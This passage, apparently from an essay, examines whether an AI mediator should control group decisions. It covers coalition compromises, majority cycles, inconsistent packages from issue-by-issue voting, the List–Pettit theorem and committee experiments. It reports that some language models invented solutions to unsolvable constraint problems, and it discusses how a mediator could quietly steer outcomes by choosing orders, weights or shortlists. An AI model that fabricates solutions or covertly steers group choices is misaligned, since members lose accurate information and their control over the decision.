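With two issues, the coalitions may need a new proposal to merge. Suppose two residents want to move about $3 million from parks to buses, and two others want to add about $3 million to both. Neither pair prefers the other's plan to the status quo, but all four would accept $3 million more for buses with parks unchanged, so the pairs can merge behind that plan. Suppose a fifth resident wants to cut parks by $4 million and leave buses alone. This resident supports the first pair's plan but not the new one, so a merger that needs everybody's consent fails. The other four have to go ahead without the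 fifth, a move Elkind and colleagues call a compromise.

| Permitted move | Options on a line | Budgets with two or more issues | Three or more yes-or-no issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person switches to a coalition at least as large | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| A whole coalition joins another | Always succeeds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Two coalitions merge behind a new proposal | Always succeeds | Can fail | Can fail |
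| Supporters of a new proposal leave two coalitions to form a larger one | Always succeeds | Always succeeds if every budget is available | Can fail |

Compromises must end as well. To see why, we can list the coalition sizes from largest to smallest and order the lists as a dictionary orders words. Each compromise creates a coalition larger than either of the two it draws from, so the list moves later in the order and never repeats. This argument allows far more moves than the first one, since 100 people have about 190 million possible lists. Elkind and colleagues left open whether compromises always finish in a reasonable number of steps, but they showed that a short route to success always exists when every budget is available.

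The last column of the table matters most for the coherence case. Suppose a town may build a park, a bus line and a library, or any combination, and has none of them. Its five residents want the following:

| Resident | Wants | Currently backs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Park | Park |
| 2 | Bus line | Bus line |
| 3 | Park and bus line | Bus line |
| 4 | Library | Library |
| 5 | Park and library | Library |

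Residents 1, 3 and 5 would all prefer the park alone to nothing. But if only Residents 1 and 3 get together, their coalition of two is no larger than the one Resident 3 would be leaving. The same is true of Residents 1 and 5. All three coalitions have to negotiate at once. In general, a group with d yes-or-no issues may need compromises among at least d coalitions, and with four issues it needs five.

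A mediator could help here by noticing that Residents 1, 3 and 5 all accept the park and suggesting it to them. It wouldn't need the power to keep other proposals off the table, and limiting the options is what caused the deadlock. If the town could build half of each project, and residents judged plans by distance, all five would prefer that to nothing and two-way compromises would be enough, though half a bus line may be useless.

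### An ending is not a stable decision

Even a successful process can stop at a proposal that a majority would replace. In the town with two budgets, suppose Ben and Cal form a coalition behind (3,3) and Ann stays alone. A larger coalition would need all three voters, and no budget is better for all of them than the status quo of (2,2). So the process ends at (3,3), which has as much support as any proposal could get. But Ann and Ben both prefer (3.5,1) to (3,3). They don't form a coalition behind it because Ann prefers the status quo to (3.5,1).

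The process also favours small changes. If people judge options by distance, anyone who supports a change also supports a smaller step in the same direction, so the smaller step has at least as many supporters. If the town were at (7,7), all three voters could support (6.9,6.9). Their coalition couldn't grow, so the process would end there, although they would all much prefer (2,2).

A more serious problem for the argument against giving the mediator control is that the proofs assume a fixed status quo. If the town adopts whatever wins and then starts again from the new budget, it could repeat the earlier cycle of (3.2,2.6), (2.5,3.1) and (3.2,3.4), even though each round of coalition-building would end after one compromise. To prevent this, the town also needs a rule about when it can reopen a settled decision.

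### A language model as the proposer

Elkind and colleagues didn't say where compromise proposals come from. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2023, to write them. The participants were simulated. For each one, GPT-3.5 also wrote a sentence of up to 15 words about how to deal with global warming, which served as the participant's ideal text. Another program turned each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that the distance between two lists measured how much the sentences differed in meaning.

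Each participant began as a coalition of one. In each round, the mediator chose a coalition and the one nearest to it, and asked GPT-3.5 for ten sentences that combined their two texts. It proposed the sentence closest to the average of the two texts, with more weight for the larger coalition's. A simulated participant accepted the proposal if it was closer to their ideal than the status quo was. In some runs, participants also accepted some texts that were worse for them than the status quo. The process ended as soon as one coalition included a majority.

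| How the mediator found a sentence | Average rounds to agreement |
|---|---|
| Best of ten, with the most effective prompt | 4.8 |
| Best of ten, with two other prompts | 5.1 and 5.5 |
| A single attempt | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

A good mediator saved a lot of time, but even random sentences eventually led to agreement. This suggests that the stopping rule makes the process finish, while skilful drafting makes it faster. The mediator had no discretion over when to stop. Briman and colleagues also imagine each coalition using its own copy of the mediator, so a group wouldn't need one mediator in charge of everybody.

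Agreement wasn't guaranteed, however. Briman and colleagues had dropped the rule that people may move only to coalitions at least as large as their own, so the earlier proof no longer applied. In some runs, nobody could leave a coalition unless enough of its members approved the new text. When participants also voted strictly by distance, some of these runs passed 10,000 rounds without a majority. All other combinations of settings converged. But the restriction on leaving led to compromises closer to what coalition members wanted.

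These results are weak evidence of how long real people would take. The same model wrote the participants' opinions and the compromises between them, and a calculation determined every vote. A person might reject a sentence because of one word that hardly affects its measured distance.

### Redrafting a single text

Human mediators often avoid competing proposals by using single-text negotiation, in which the mediator writes one draft, asks each side what is wrong with it, and revises it until the sides accept it or give up. In 2003 Mark Klein and colleagues studied a computerised version for contracts with many linked clauses. The mediator makes a random change to the draft, and each side accepts or rejects the result. If both accept, the new draft replaces the old one. Otherwise the mediator tries a different change to the old draft. The process ends after a fixed number of proposals.

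If both sides accept only drafts they like better than the last one, the text can never return to an earlier version. If the number of possible drafts is also finite, revision eventually ends even without a limit on proposals. This depends on everyone having to accept each draft. If a majority were enough, the town could redraft its single budget from (2,2) to (3,3) to (3.5,1) and back to (2,2).

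A mediator can still do harm under unanimity by choosing what to propose first. Starting from (7,7), Ann, Ben and Cal would all accept either (2,2) or (4,4). Once the town has either budget, no further change has unanimous support. A mediator that proposed (4,4) first would therefore settle the total at $8 million instead of $4 million, even with no power over when the process ended.

In *From Divergence to Consensus*, Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025) tested a system of this kind with human participants, who answered a question in a group chat. A language model drafted a proposal from their answers. If anyone rejected it, the model asked why and chose one of five strategies for the next draft: clarifying a misunderstanding, summarising the discussion, stressing common ground, suggesting a compromise or reframing the question. This process continued until the participants agreed or the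 discussion ended. Groups with ChatGPT 4.0 needed fewer rounds than groups with Mistral Large 2 or Jamba-Instruct.

So a better drafter can save human groups time as well. But the experiment only compared models, so it can't show whether people would have kept asking for changes without a mediator to choose the strategy. The Habermas Machine experiments can't show this either, because the researchers fixed the number of rounds.

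### Rounds of critique among AI agents

Experiments with AI agents also provide data on how revision ends, although the agents have no stake in the result. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had language models play panels of medical specialists who reviewed a report on a difficult case. In each round, every specialist either accepted the report or rejected it with a critique, and a moderator then decided whether to revise it. The review ended when all the specialists accepted the report, the moderator found nothing substantial to change, a revision exactly repeated an earlier version, or the panel had completed five rounds.

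The process ran 3,040 times, using eight models on 190 cases with two report formats. The specialists accepted the first draft unanimously in 39.6% of runs. They had agreed in 84.7% by the end of the second round and in 97.8% by the end of the process. Of the other 66 runs, 41 reached the limit of five rounds and 25 ended because the moderator found nothing left to change. No run ended because of an exact repeat.

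The votes do show some of the trouble that the coherence case predicts, since a revision that satisfies one critic can upset someone who was content before. Among specialists who had accepted the previous draft, 7.4% rejected the new one after the first revision and 29.7% did after the third. The share of critics whom a revision won over fell from 83.1% after the first revision to 62.4% after the fourth. These figures cover only panels that still disagreed, so later rounds contain the more stubborn disputes. Still, they suggest that extra rounds become less useful, and a fixed limit is a reasonable response.

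Reports that took more rounds didn't score higher either. On a scale from 0 to 3, an automated judge gave an average of 2.53 to reports that took one round, 2.42 to those that took two and 2.44 to those that took three or more. The judge rated the cases as about equally complex, so harder cases don't obviously explain the difference. But Bokov and colleagues didn't compare stopping and continuing on the same draft, so they can't say whether the extra rounds helped the panels that needed them.

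The high rate of agreement may not carry over to people, because in each run one model played the moderator and all the specialists. The cases also had known diagnoses, whereas Ann and Cal want different budgets, and a clearer draft won't change what they want.

### Rules for stopping

A stopping rule removes discretion only if somebody can apply it without much judgement. A program can count rounds or compare a new draft with all the previous ones. Telling whether a change is substantial or an argument is new takes more judgement, so whoever decides has some control over when the discussion ends.

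Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, use both kinds of rule. In their system, several language models act as jurors and debate whether another model's reasoning contains errors. The debate ends if a full round produces no new substantive argument, if all the jurors agree, if the moderator detects that they are going in circles, or if they reach a maximum number of turns. The moderator also chooses who speaks next. The designers don't show it the problem or the reasoning under debate, because they worried that a moderator with its own opinion would become an extra juror and could suppress dissent by never calling on the dissenters.

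This restriction may have made the choice of moderator matter less. Wang and colleagues tried different moderators with two juries of freely downloadable models and measured how accurately each jury found faulty steps, on a scale from 0 to 100. Changing the moderator moved the score by up to 3.7 points for one jury and 2.6 for the other. In another version, where the moderator saw everything and wrote the verdict itself after reading the jurors' initial findings, the differences were 6.4 and 6.1 points. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the restriction may not be what reduced the differences.

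Cycle detection is the most direct way to prevent endless cycling. The town could keep a list of every budget it has adopted and stop when one comes up again. In the original example, this would end the voting after three votes, when (2,2) returned. If each service can receive between $0 and $10 million in steps of $100,000, there are 10,201 possible budgets, so one must eventually repeat. But that could take thousands of votes, so people would also need a round limit. Cycle detection works less well for written texts, because a mediator can reword a statement indefinitely without repeating it exactly. A program could treat texts with nearly the same meaning as repeats, but somebody would have to decide how similar they must be.

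The group also has to know which text it will adopt when the rule stops the revisions. It could keep the latest text that a majority accepted, return to the original status quo, or apply a fixed counting rule to all the texts in the cycle. In AI Consilium, when a panel reached the five-round limit, the system kept the moderator's last revision without another vote. In every run, a final step rewrote the report after the specialists had finished reviewing it. That may be fine for a medical summary, but a group that disagrees about policy would be letting the mediator decide the final wording. The group could avoid this by adopting only the exact text that members last approved.

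### When the right to reopen protects voters

A limit on rounds has another drawback if only the mediator can make proposals. A known deadline helps a sole proposer and removes the possibility of endless revision, which can restrain the mediator.

Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, explain this with an example in which three people divide $10 in whole dollars. The first person makes all the proposals, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. The first and second people start with $3 each, and the third starts with $4.

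If the group can vote only once, the proposer asks for $7, leaves the second person with $3 and gives the third nothing. The second person loses nothing by this and votes for it.

Now suppose the proposer can probably reopen any decision. Once the third person has nothing, that person has nothing more to lose, so the proposer can ask for all $10 and get the third person's vote, leaving the second person with nothing. To prevent this, the second person rejects any proposal that leaves the third with less than $3. The proposer can therefore take only $1 from the third person, and the final division is $4, $3 and $3.

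The second person has a self-interested reason to want the third person to have $3. It gives the third person a reason to vote against later attempts to take more, which protects the second person's own share. Diermeier and Fong conclude that a proposer would prefer to give up the power to reopen decisions. If the mediator were the sole proposer, a rule that made the first agreement final would end revision but also remove the second person's protection.

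Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, study a committee that may have several proposers and keeps amending a policy until each of them has either declined to offer an amendment or failed to win enough votes for one. They point out that real bodies often stop this way, when discussion runs out. The EU's Council of Ministers, for example, takes more than 80% of its decisions without a final vote. The model also covers the Council's arrangement, in which the European Commission makes the proposals but can't vote.

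They find that the policies on which such a committee can stop form a "weakly stable set". No winning coalition that includes a proposer would strictly prefer to swap one policy in the set for another, but some such coalition would accept a switch from any policy outside the set to one inside it. In the four-option example from the previous section, w and y form such a set, which fits the earlier result that a proposer starting from z gets only y when there is no deadline.

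Ali and colleagues read both papers as evidence that unlimited reconsideration severely limits a proposer's power. Anesi and Seidmann show that a chair who decides the order in which members propose can affect the result only through the order used for the initial policy.

These results have limits. Anesi and Seidmann assume that everyone would rather accept any policy than bargain forever, which is more plausible for ministers than for software agents that lose little by continuing. Their theory also makes no prediction for the simple cycle of A, B and C in which any voter may propose, because that cycle has no weakly stable set. Diermeier and Fong's result requires that money has a smallest unit and that voters expect the issue to be reopened.

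Diermeier and Fong's model also has equilibria in which the proposer chooses some proposals at random and eventually gets everything. They argue that these equilibria disappear if the legislature has to decide collectively whether to discuss a policy. A group could use the same safeguard with an AI mediator by letting it draft every revision but requiring members to vote before it reopens a decision.

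## Does voting issue by issue produce packages that do not fit together?

The one-issue rule ended the town's cycle, but it can cause the remaining failure that the coherence case predicts, a package whose parts do not fit together. The town avoided this because it could carry out any combination of parks and bus budgets. When some combinations are impossible, a series of sensible majority votes can select one of them.

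### Three projects and money for two

Suppose a village is considering a pool, a library and a hall. Each costs $1 million, and the village has $2 million. Its three voters would all rather have any two projects than one or none, and they rank the affordable pairs like this:

| | Likes best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | Pool and library | Pool and hall | Library and hall |
| Eli | Pool and hall | Library and hall | Pool and library |
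| Fay | Library and hall | Pool and library | Pool and hall |

If the village votes on each project separately and everyone backs the two in their favourite pair, all three projects pass two to one. The village has then approved $3 million of spending but has only $2 million. Nobody wanted that package, and each voter's own plan was affordable. The city councillors who approved a park and a bus line but refused the tax rise had the same problem.

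Voting issue by issue can do harm even when the resulting package is feasible. Suppose the village could borrow the third million, but on such bad terms that every voter ranks building all three projects last among the eight possible combinations. Separate votes would still produce that package. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, trace such results to non-separable preferences, which Kadane had ruled out by assumption. Dot, for example, opposes the hall only because she expects the village to build both the pool and the library, and she would want the hall if either of those failed. Lacy and Niou show that when voters have such preferences, majority voting on each issue can select a package that would lose a head-to-head vote against any other, or even one that every voter ranks last.

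Packages that do not fit together are probably common when people vote issue by issue on several expensive projects. In *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011) built a mathematical model of voters who care about the total cost and found that this concern makes their preferences non-separable.

Voters who see the problem coming may still fail to avoid it if they all vote at once. Dot could withdraw her support from the library, hoping to end up with the pool and the hall. Eli could likewise withdraw his support from the pool, and Fay hers from the hall. If all three do this, each project gets one vote and the village builds nothing.

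It helps to hold the votes one after another and announce each result. Once the pool and the library have passed, all three voters will reject the hall, because they all prefer two projects to three. Lacy and Niou find that sequential voting prevents a group from choosing a package that loses to every other. If voters know the earlier results, the last vote is a choice between two complete packages, and a majority won't choose one that would lose to every other.

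They find that vote trading gives the same protection, so a group that stops its AI mediator from enforcing trades loses one source of that protection. They also point out that both remedies are easier to use in legislatures than in referendums. A mediator that collects everybody's answers at the same time works more like a referendum.

### Packages that nobody voted for

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when people vote on three proposals separately, the winning combination may be the one with the fewest supporters. An earlier draft by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker gives a three-voter example with the same pattern as the village's. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) shows that the winning combination and all those sufficiently close to it may have no supporters.

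The draft also examines the ballots of about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County, who voted on 28 California propositions in 1990. Not one of them voted for the winning side on all 28, which is less surprising given that there are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions. The results for three related proposals to borrow money for the environment are more informative. The county approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three.

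But an unpopular combination may still fit together, as it would if California borrowed for two purposes and not a third. It may also be many people's second choice. If a combination gains a point each time it matches a voter on an issue and loses a point each time it doesn't, Brams and colleagues prove that separate votes always select the combination with the highest score. In the village, building everything scores 3, because each voter agrees with two of its parts and disagrees with the third. Each affordable pair scores 1. The unaffordable package is the best compromise by this measure, so the village can't expect to find the problem by looking for a package with little support.

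Brams and colleagues also show that a majority cycle is a special case of the same paradox. Suppose we ask each of the three voters who ranked A, B and C at the start whether they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each voter says yes twice and no once, but each question gets a majority of yes votes. As in the village, each voter's answers are consistent, but the group's are not. A group is therefore unlikely to remove one of these problems without accepting a drawback somewhere else.

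### The List and Pettit theorem

In the village, each project has two supporters and one opponent. A procedure that treats all voters alike and all projects alike must therefore reach the same decision on all three projects. If the village builds all of them, it runs out of money, and if it builds none, it leaves unspent $2 million that every voter wanted to spend.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves a general version of this. One of its examples is a court that must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant's conduct would have broken it. A majority accepts each point, yet a majority finds the defendant not liable.

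The theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge a set of connected propositions. The set includes P, Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". List and Pettit want the group's judgments to be:

- complete, so that for every proposition the group accepts either it or its denial;
- consistent, so that the group never accepts both;
- deductively closed, so that the group accepts whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted.

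They assume that each member's own judgments meet these requirements. They then prove that no procedure can always deliver such judgments for the group if it also satisfies three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of members' judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

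The court example proves the result for three people. Let P be "the contract was valid" and Q be "the defendant's conduct broke it". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q". By anonymity and systematicity, the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it must also accept "P and Q", which it has denied. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to deny P, deny Q and accept "P and Q", which is also a contradiction.

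The theorem doesn't show how often groups get into this position. List and Pettit note that majority voting produces consistent judgments if an odd number of members can stand in a single line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who don't. Dot, Eli and Fay can't be lined up this way, but when a group can, its judgments are those of the middle member, much as the median voter settles a single budget.

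### Five ways to repair the village's package

Something has to break the symmetry between the three projects, unless the village is content to build nothing.

| Repair | What the village builds | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| The mediator drops a project | Any of the three pairs | The mediator's judgment |
| The village takes the projects in a fixed order | The first two | The order |
| The village votes on whole packages | Nothing settled, because the pairs form a cycle | A rule for breaking cycles |
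| A formula picks the nearest affordable package | Nothing settled, because the pairs tie | Weights or a tie-break |
| Every project needs more than two-thirds of the vote | Nothing | The threshold |

**The mediator drops a project.** List and Pettit discuss a limited form of this, in which a group gives somebody the power to resolve contradictions when they arise, subject to appeal. This would give an AI mediator far less control than the coherence case calls for, but still enough to choose the winning pair of projects. If the mediator dropped the hall, Eli and Fay would both have preferred it to drop the pool. But whichever project it drops, the mediator can reply that a majority backed each of the two it kept. If the village faced the same choice every year, the mediator could give Dot her favourite pair each time without making any decision that looked wrong on its own.

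Drawing lots among the three pairs would produce equally coherent packages without favouring anyone. A mediator might know something useful that a lottery doesn't take into account, such as that Eli needs the hall for his work while the others hardly mind which pair they get. But it can tell the members this before they vote without having any power to decide.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) analyses a rule called "priority to the past". The group takes propositions one at a time in a fixed order and follows its usual view, such as the majority's, unless its earlier decisions already determine the answer, so its decisions can never contradict one another. If the village takes the pool first, the library second and the hall third, it approves the pool and the library, and those decisions rule out the hall.

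The drawback is that the order now decides the outcome, because the last project always loses. For the city council, the order also decides whether taxes rise. If it votes on taxes first, it rejects the rise and can then afford only the project it votes on next. If it votes on the two projects first, it approves both and has to raise taxes, which two out of three councillors oppose. List proves that the order must sometimes affect the outcome for any group that uses this rule, accepts any combination of rational views, treats its members alike and always reaches a complete set of decisions.

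A fixed order also gives people a reason to vote insincerely, as List points out. When the order is pool, library, hall, honest voting gives Eli the pair he likes least. If he votes against the pool even though he wants it, the pool fails, the library and the hall pass, and he gets his second choice.

The village could instead let each new decision replace the oldest one. If it started with the pool and the library, Eli and Fay would vote for the hall, which would replace the pool. Dot and Eli would then bring back the pool in place of the library, and Dot and Fay would bring back the library in place of the hall, leaving the village with the pool and the library again.

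*The Condorcet set* proves that the packages some order of voting can produce are exactly those in which no further majority decision can be restored without giving up another. In the village these are the three pairs, so no order leads honest voters to a single project. With ten equally expensive projects that all have majority support, and money for four, there are 210 such packages. Someone who set the order could choose any of them, but couldn't include a project that a majority opposed. When a group divides a fixed sum and the amounts that majorities support add up to too much, the order determines who bears the cuts, but nobody gets more than the amount a majority supports for them.

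A fixed order can also reject a project that everybody wants, which is worse than choosing between rival majorities. Suppose the village has $3 million and adds a clinic, also costing $1 million, to the end of the list. Everybody wants the clinic as well as their favourite pair. If they vote honestly, the pool, the library and the hall pass two to one and use up the money, leaving none for the clinic, the only project with unanimous support. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, prove that this can happen whenever four or more decisions conflict together but would fit if any one of them were dropped. The village can't prevent this by choosing a better order in advance, because whichever project comes last might be the one that everybody wants.

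It can, however, use the ballots to set the order. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, one standard rule repeatedly adds the project with the most support per dollar among those that still fit the budget. This rule would fund the clinic first. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) uses it as a benchmark for language models. Nobody has to judge the order case by case, but the rule can be harsh on minorities. If 51 of 100 voters all back the same projects, and those projects use up the budget, the other 49 may get nothing.

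**The village votes on whole packages.** If the ballot lists only affordable packages, the winner will be affordable. But majority preferences over pairs of projects form a cycle. Dot and Fay prefer the pool and library to the pool and hall, Dot and Eli prefer the pool and hall to the library and hall, and Eli and Fay prefer the library and hall to the pool and library. Open majority rule would go round this cycle, so the village would need a fixed counting rule and a tie-break.

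Brams and colleagues suggest that people could approve as many packages as they like, or rank them. They warn that this becomes a burden with more than about eight packages. Six yes-or-no issues make 64, so somebody would have to draw up a shortlist, which brings back the power that comes from bundling.

**A formula picks the affordable package nearest to the voters' favourites.** It could count the issues on which a package differs from each voter's favourite, add up the counts, and choose the package with the smallest total. The three pairs tie at 4, a single project scores 5, and building nothing scores 6. *The Condorcet set* considers a family of such formulas, which differ in how heavily they penalise a package that is far from somebody's favourite. In most settings, only the simple total always selects the package chosen by separate majority votes when that package fits together.

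A formula also needs weights. If a disagreement about the hall counts for slightly less than one about the pool or the library, the formula drops the hall. *The Condorcet set* proves that suitable weights can make a formula of this kind choose any package that some order could produce. Someone who set the weights after seeing the ballots would therefore have as much power as someone who set the order. The group can avoid this by fixing the weights before anyone votes. It also has to fix the list of issues, because splitting the library into a building and a book collection would count the library twice.

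**Every project needs more than two-thirds of the vote.** List and Pettit report that a group's decisions never contradict one another if each of k propositions needs a share of the vote greater than (k − 1)/k. With three projects, if more than two-thirds of voters back each one, fewer than a third oppose each one, so at least one voter must back all three. But every voter's own plan is affordable, so no voter backs all three, and the three projects can't all pass. The drawback is that the group may fail to act. Each of the village's projects has exactly two-thirds of the vote, so all of them fail. A group with ten connected propositions would need majorities of more than 90%.

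### Checking a package and choosing one

These repairs combine two jobs. The first is noticing that the pool, the library and the hall together cost more than the village has, which it can do by adding up the three costs. The second is deciding which of them to give up, which is a political choice because every affordable pair is somebody's favourite and somebody else's last choice, and nothing in the budget is a reason to prefer one pair over another.

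In the coherence case, the need for the first job counts as a reason to give the mediator the second. The case's sixth premise, that nobody can know in advance which issues will depend on each other, is often true. A group discussing a new pool may not realise until late in the discussion that the pool needs a car park on the site planned for the library. But a mediator that spots this link only needs to report it. The group can then apply a rule it has already adopted or vote again.

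Besides objecting, a mediator could list the packages that keep as many majority decisions as possible, or suggest a smaller hall so that all three projects fit. It would need the right to make suggestions, but not to exclude anyone else's. With 210 packages, a full list would be useless, and a mediator that picked five to show the members would regain much of its control over the agenda. A published rule, such as support per dollar, could produce the shortlist instead.

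It isn't always clear whether a package fits together. Adding up costs is easy, but members may disagree about whether a town can expand its airport and still meet its climate target. A mediator that could bar any package it judged inconsistent would control which packages members could choose. It would be safer for the mediator to point out possible conflicts and let members decide whether they are real, except where the conflict is a matter of arithmetic or law.

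### Can language models do the checking?

Recent tests suggest that they can do much of it, especially with a solver, a program that searches for a combination satisfying a formal list of constraints. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, gave models 77 problems such as scheduling shifts, seating guests and packing items within a limit. For the 14 problems that had no solution, the correct answer was that none existed.

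When Sarkar asked the main model, Gemma 4, for an immediate answer, it invented solutions to 3 of the 14 impossible problems. When it reasoned step by step first, it invented none and gave the right kind of answer to 98.7% of all the problems. That figure fell to 89.6% when it translated each problem into formal constraints for a solver, mainly because it often mistranslated the scheduling problems. Unlike step-by-step reasoning, however, a solver can prove that the stated constraints conflict.

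How the solver reports a conflict can strongly affect the model's answer. When the solver told a weaker model only that its constraints had no solution, the model still gave a false solution to 79% of the impossible problems. When the solver also identified the conflicting constraints, the figure fell to 7%. There were few impossible problems, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable, but the gap is large. For a group, a false solution would be worse than no solution, because the members would never learn that they had a choice to make.

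Sarkar's program finds the conflict by removing constraints one at a time and putting each back only if the conflict disappears without it. Every constraint left at the end is necessary for the conflict. In the village, these would be the three approvals and the spending limit. The village could resolve the conflict by changing any one of the four, and the program doesn't recommend which one to change.

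Even this neutral procedure can influence the choice. Suppose four projects pass and the village has money for two. Any three would exceed the budget, so the program drops the first project it tests and reports a conflict among the other three. The members might then look for cuts only among those three. A mediator should therefore report all such conflicts, or simply the total cost.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes cases where models misjudged their own work. In one, a model reviewed a set of constraints that had no solution, wrongly identified a harmless zero in the data as the cause, and produced a repair that still had no solution. In another, the constraints for a river-crossing puzzle required eight crossings, which would have left the boat on the wrong shore. A program that tested the effect of deleting constraints traced the fault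 to the rule about alternating crossings, and the model could then fix it.

A third case shows a limit of consistency checks. The model translated six sentences faithfully, but together they were too weak to support the conclusion the problem required. A solver can't find a conflict with a constraint nobody wrote down. If the village's list omits the rule that a pool needs a car park, a package with a pool and no car park will pass. Sarkar notes that a model may also add a requirement that isn't in the problem, making a workable plan look impossible. Members therefore need to be able to read and correct the list of constraints as well as the verdict.

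These were mostly puzzles and planning problems with agreed rules. Damle and Faltings came closer to a public decision by asking older models to choose projects in 24 participatory budgeting exercises, each with 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. But the researchers told the models to maximise total voter approvals, so they had already settled the political question of what to aim for.

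In one version, the models received only the voters' age, sex and education instead of their votes. They sometimes did better than they had with the actual votes. That may make the models useful for predicting what people want, but it also means a mediator could produce an affordable and apparently popular package without consulting anyone.

Language models can also help design the rule for choosing projects, before there is a package to repair. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) combines language models with an evolutionary search, which generates many candidate rules and builds on the better ones. The search favors rules that do well on both total benefit and fairness, which theorists have proved to be in tension. A group could adopt such a rule before anyone knew which projects would gain from it. Its members would still have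 to decide how much total benefit to give up for fairness, but they could decide once and in public instead of leaving the choice to the mediator each time the parts of a package didn't fit together.

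## How often groups cycle in practice, and what deliberation changes

The coherence case assumes that real groups follow the chains of majority votes in McKelvey's theorem. Political scientists have tested that assumption since the 1970s.

### Committees with no stable point

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, asked committees of five to choose a point on a plane. Each member had an ideal point and earned more money the closer the committee's choice was to it. Meetings started from a point near the edge that suited nobody. The rules were about as close to open majority rule as an orderly meeting can get. Any member the experimenter called on could propose a replacement, a majority could adopt it, and the meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

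In one series, the ideal points met Plott's condition, so one member's ideal point would beat every other option. Wilson (1982), in *Institutional Effects on Committee Behavior*, reanalysed the results and calculated how far from that stable point the committees ended up, with ten committees in each group:

| Average distance from the stable point | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Members could discuss proposals | 4.7 | 14.3 |
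| Members could not | 5.8 | 12.3 |

Discussion made little difference, but the amount of money at stake made a large one. Committees playing for small sums strayed much further, so low-stakes experiments may exaggerate how erratic majority rule is.

Fiorina and Plott then moved one member's ideal point by 15 units, from (39,68) to (51,59), which left every option beatable. The outcomes averaged (45,62), close to where they had been before, and spread out only slightly more. They should have scattered across the plane if the lack of a stable point made majority rule chaotic. Fiorina and Plott wrote that "the pattern of experimental findings does not explode".

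*Toward a Theory of Legislative Decision* (Ferejohn, Fiorina and Weisberg, 1978) examines how these meetings ended. Many rivals could beat any given proposal, but members rarely put more than a few of them to a vote. Eventually the committee accepted a fairly successful proposal and stopped. Ferejohn and colleagues wondered whether the members were bored, then suggested another explanation based on an option's vulnerability, which is the number of majorities that could agree on something better. In the town, (7,7) is vulnerable to all four possible majorities, because Ann, Ben and Cal would all prefer the same alternative to it. The budget (2,2) is vulnerable to three and (4,4) to only two. The committees tended to stop at or near points with low vulnerability, as did eight others that McKelvey, Ordeshook and Winer had run with a different arrangement of ideal points.

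Another prediction is that committees will choose from the uncovered set, which contains every option that no other option covers. In 2006 Bianco and colleagues re-examined most of the existing committee experiments and found that more than 90% of the chosen points lay inside it. This is impressive where the set is small, but it doesn't show that members reached those points by reasoning, because a committee that just compromised between its members' positions would often end up in the same area.

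Groups may also stop because changing a decision takes effort. Herzberg and Wilson (1987), in *Equilibrium Results in Committee Settings*, showed that outcomes can be stable even when this effort is small. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal will each vote for a new budget only if it brings spending at least $0.5 million closer to their ideal. Then (2.8,2.8) is stable, because no budget is that much better for any two of them. The town's original cycle would also have stopped at its second step, because replacing (3,3) with (3.5,1) brought spending only $0.47 million closer to Ben's ideal.

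This explanation partly supports the coherence case's third premise, that a mediator could unsettle a group by making rival proposals effortless.

### Twenty decisions in a row

Most of these committees made only one decision, but a group has to decide repeatedly to show whether it keeps changing its mind. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, had committees do this with two of the original arrangements of ideal points. Again, whether a stable point existed made no noticeable difference. But where there was one, the committees drifted away from it over time.

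A larger experiment at the University of Cologne used the same approach to test a 1982 claim by the political scientist William Riker. He argued that majority decisions should swing widely when there is no stable point, and that the swings should grow with conflict because the losers have more reason to overturn the result. The 240 participants formed 48 committees of five, and each committee made 20 decisions on a plane of 200 by 150 units. Before each decision, a computer randomly picked one member, who could keep the current point or propose one rival. The winning point became the status quo for the next decision.

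Half the committees had a stable point and half did not. Half also had ideal points much further apart than the others. This is how far the average decision moved from the one before:

| | Stable point | No stable point |
|---|---|---|
| Low conflict | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| High conflict | 24.9 | 27.5 |

Conflict had a large effect, but removing the stable point had a small one that was statistically borderline under low conflict and indistinguishable from chance under high conflict. Riker was therefore right that conflict unsettles a group, but it did so with or without a stable point.

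Of the 24 committees with a stable point, 15 chose it at least once, and 12 of those later left it, probably for reasons of fairness. The member whose ideal point was furthest from the stable point earned little there, and committees tended to end up somewhat closer to that member's ideal point. In a quarter of all decisions across the experiment, the proposer suggested something that paid them less than the status quo. Committees were also more likely to accept a proposal if it raised the lowest payment.

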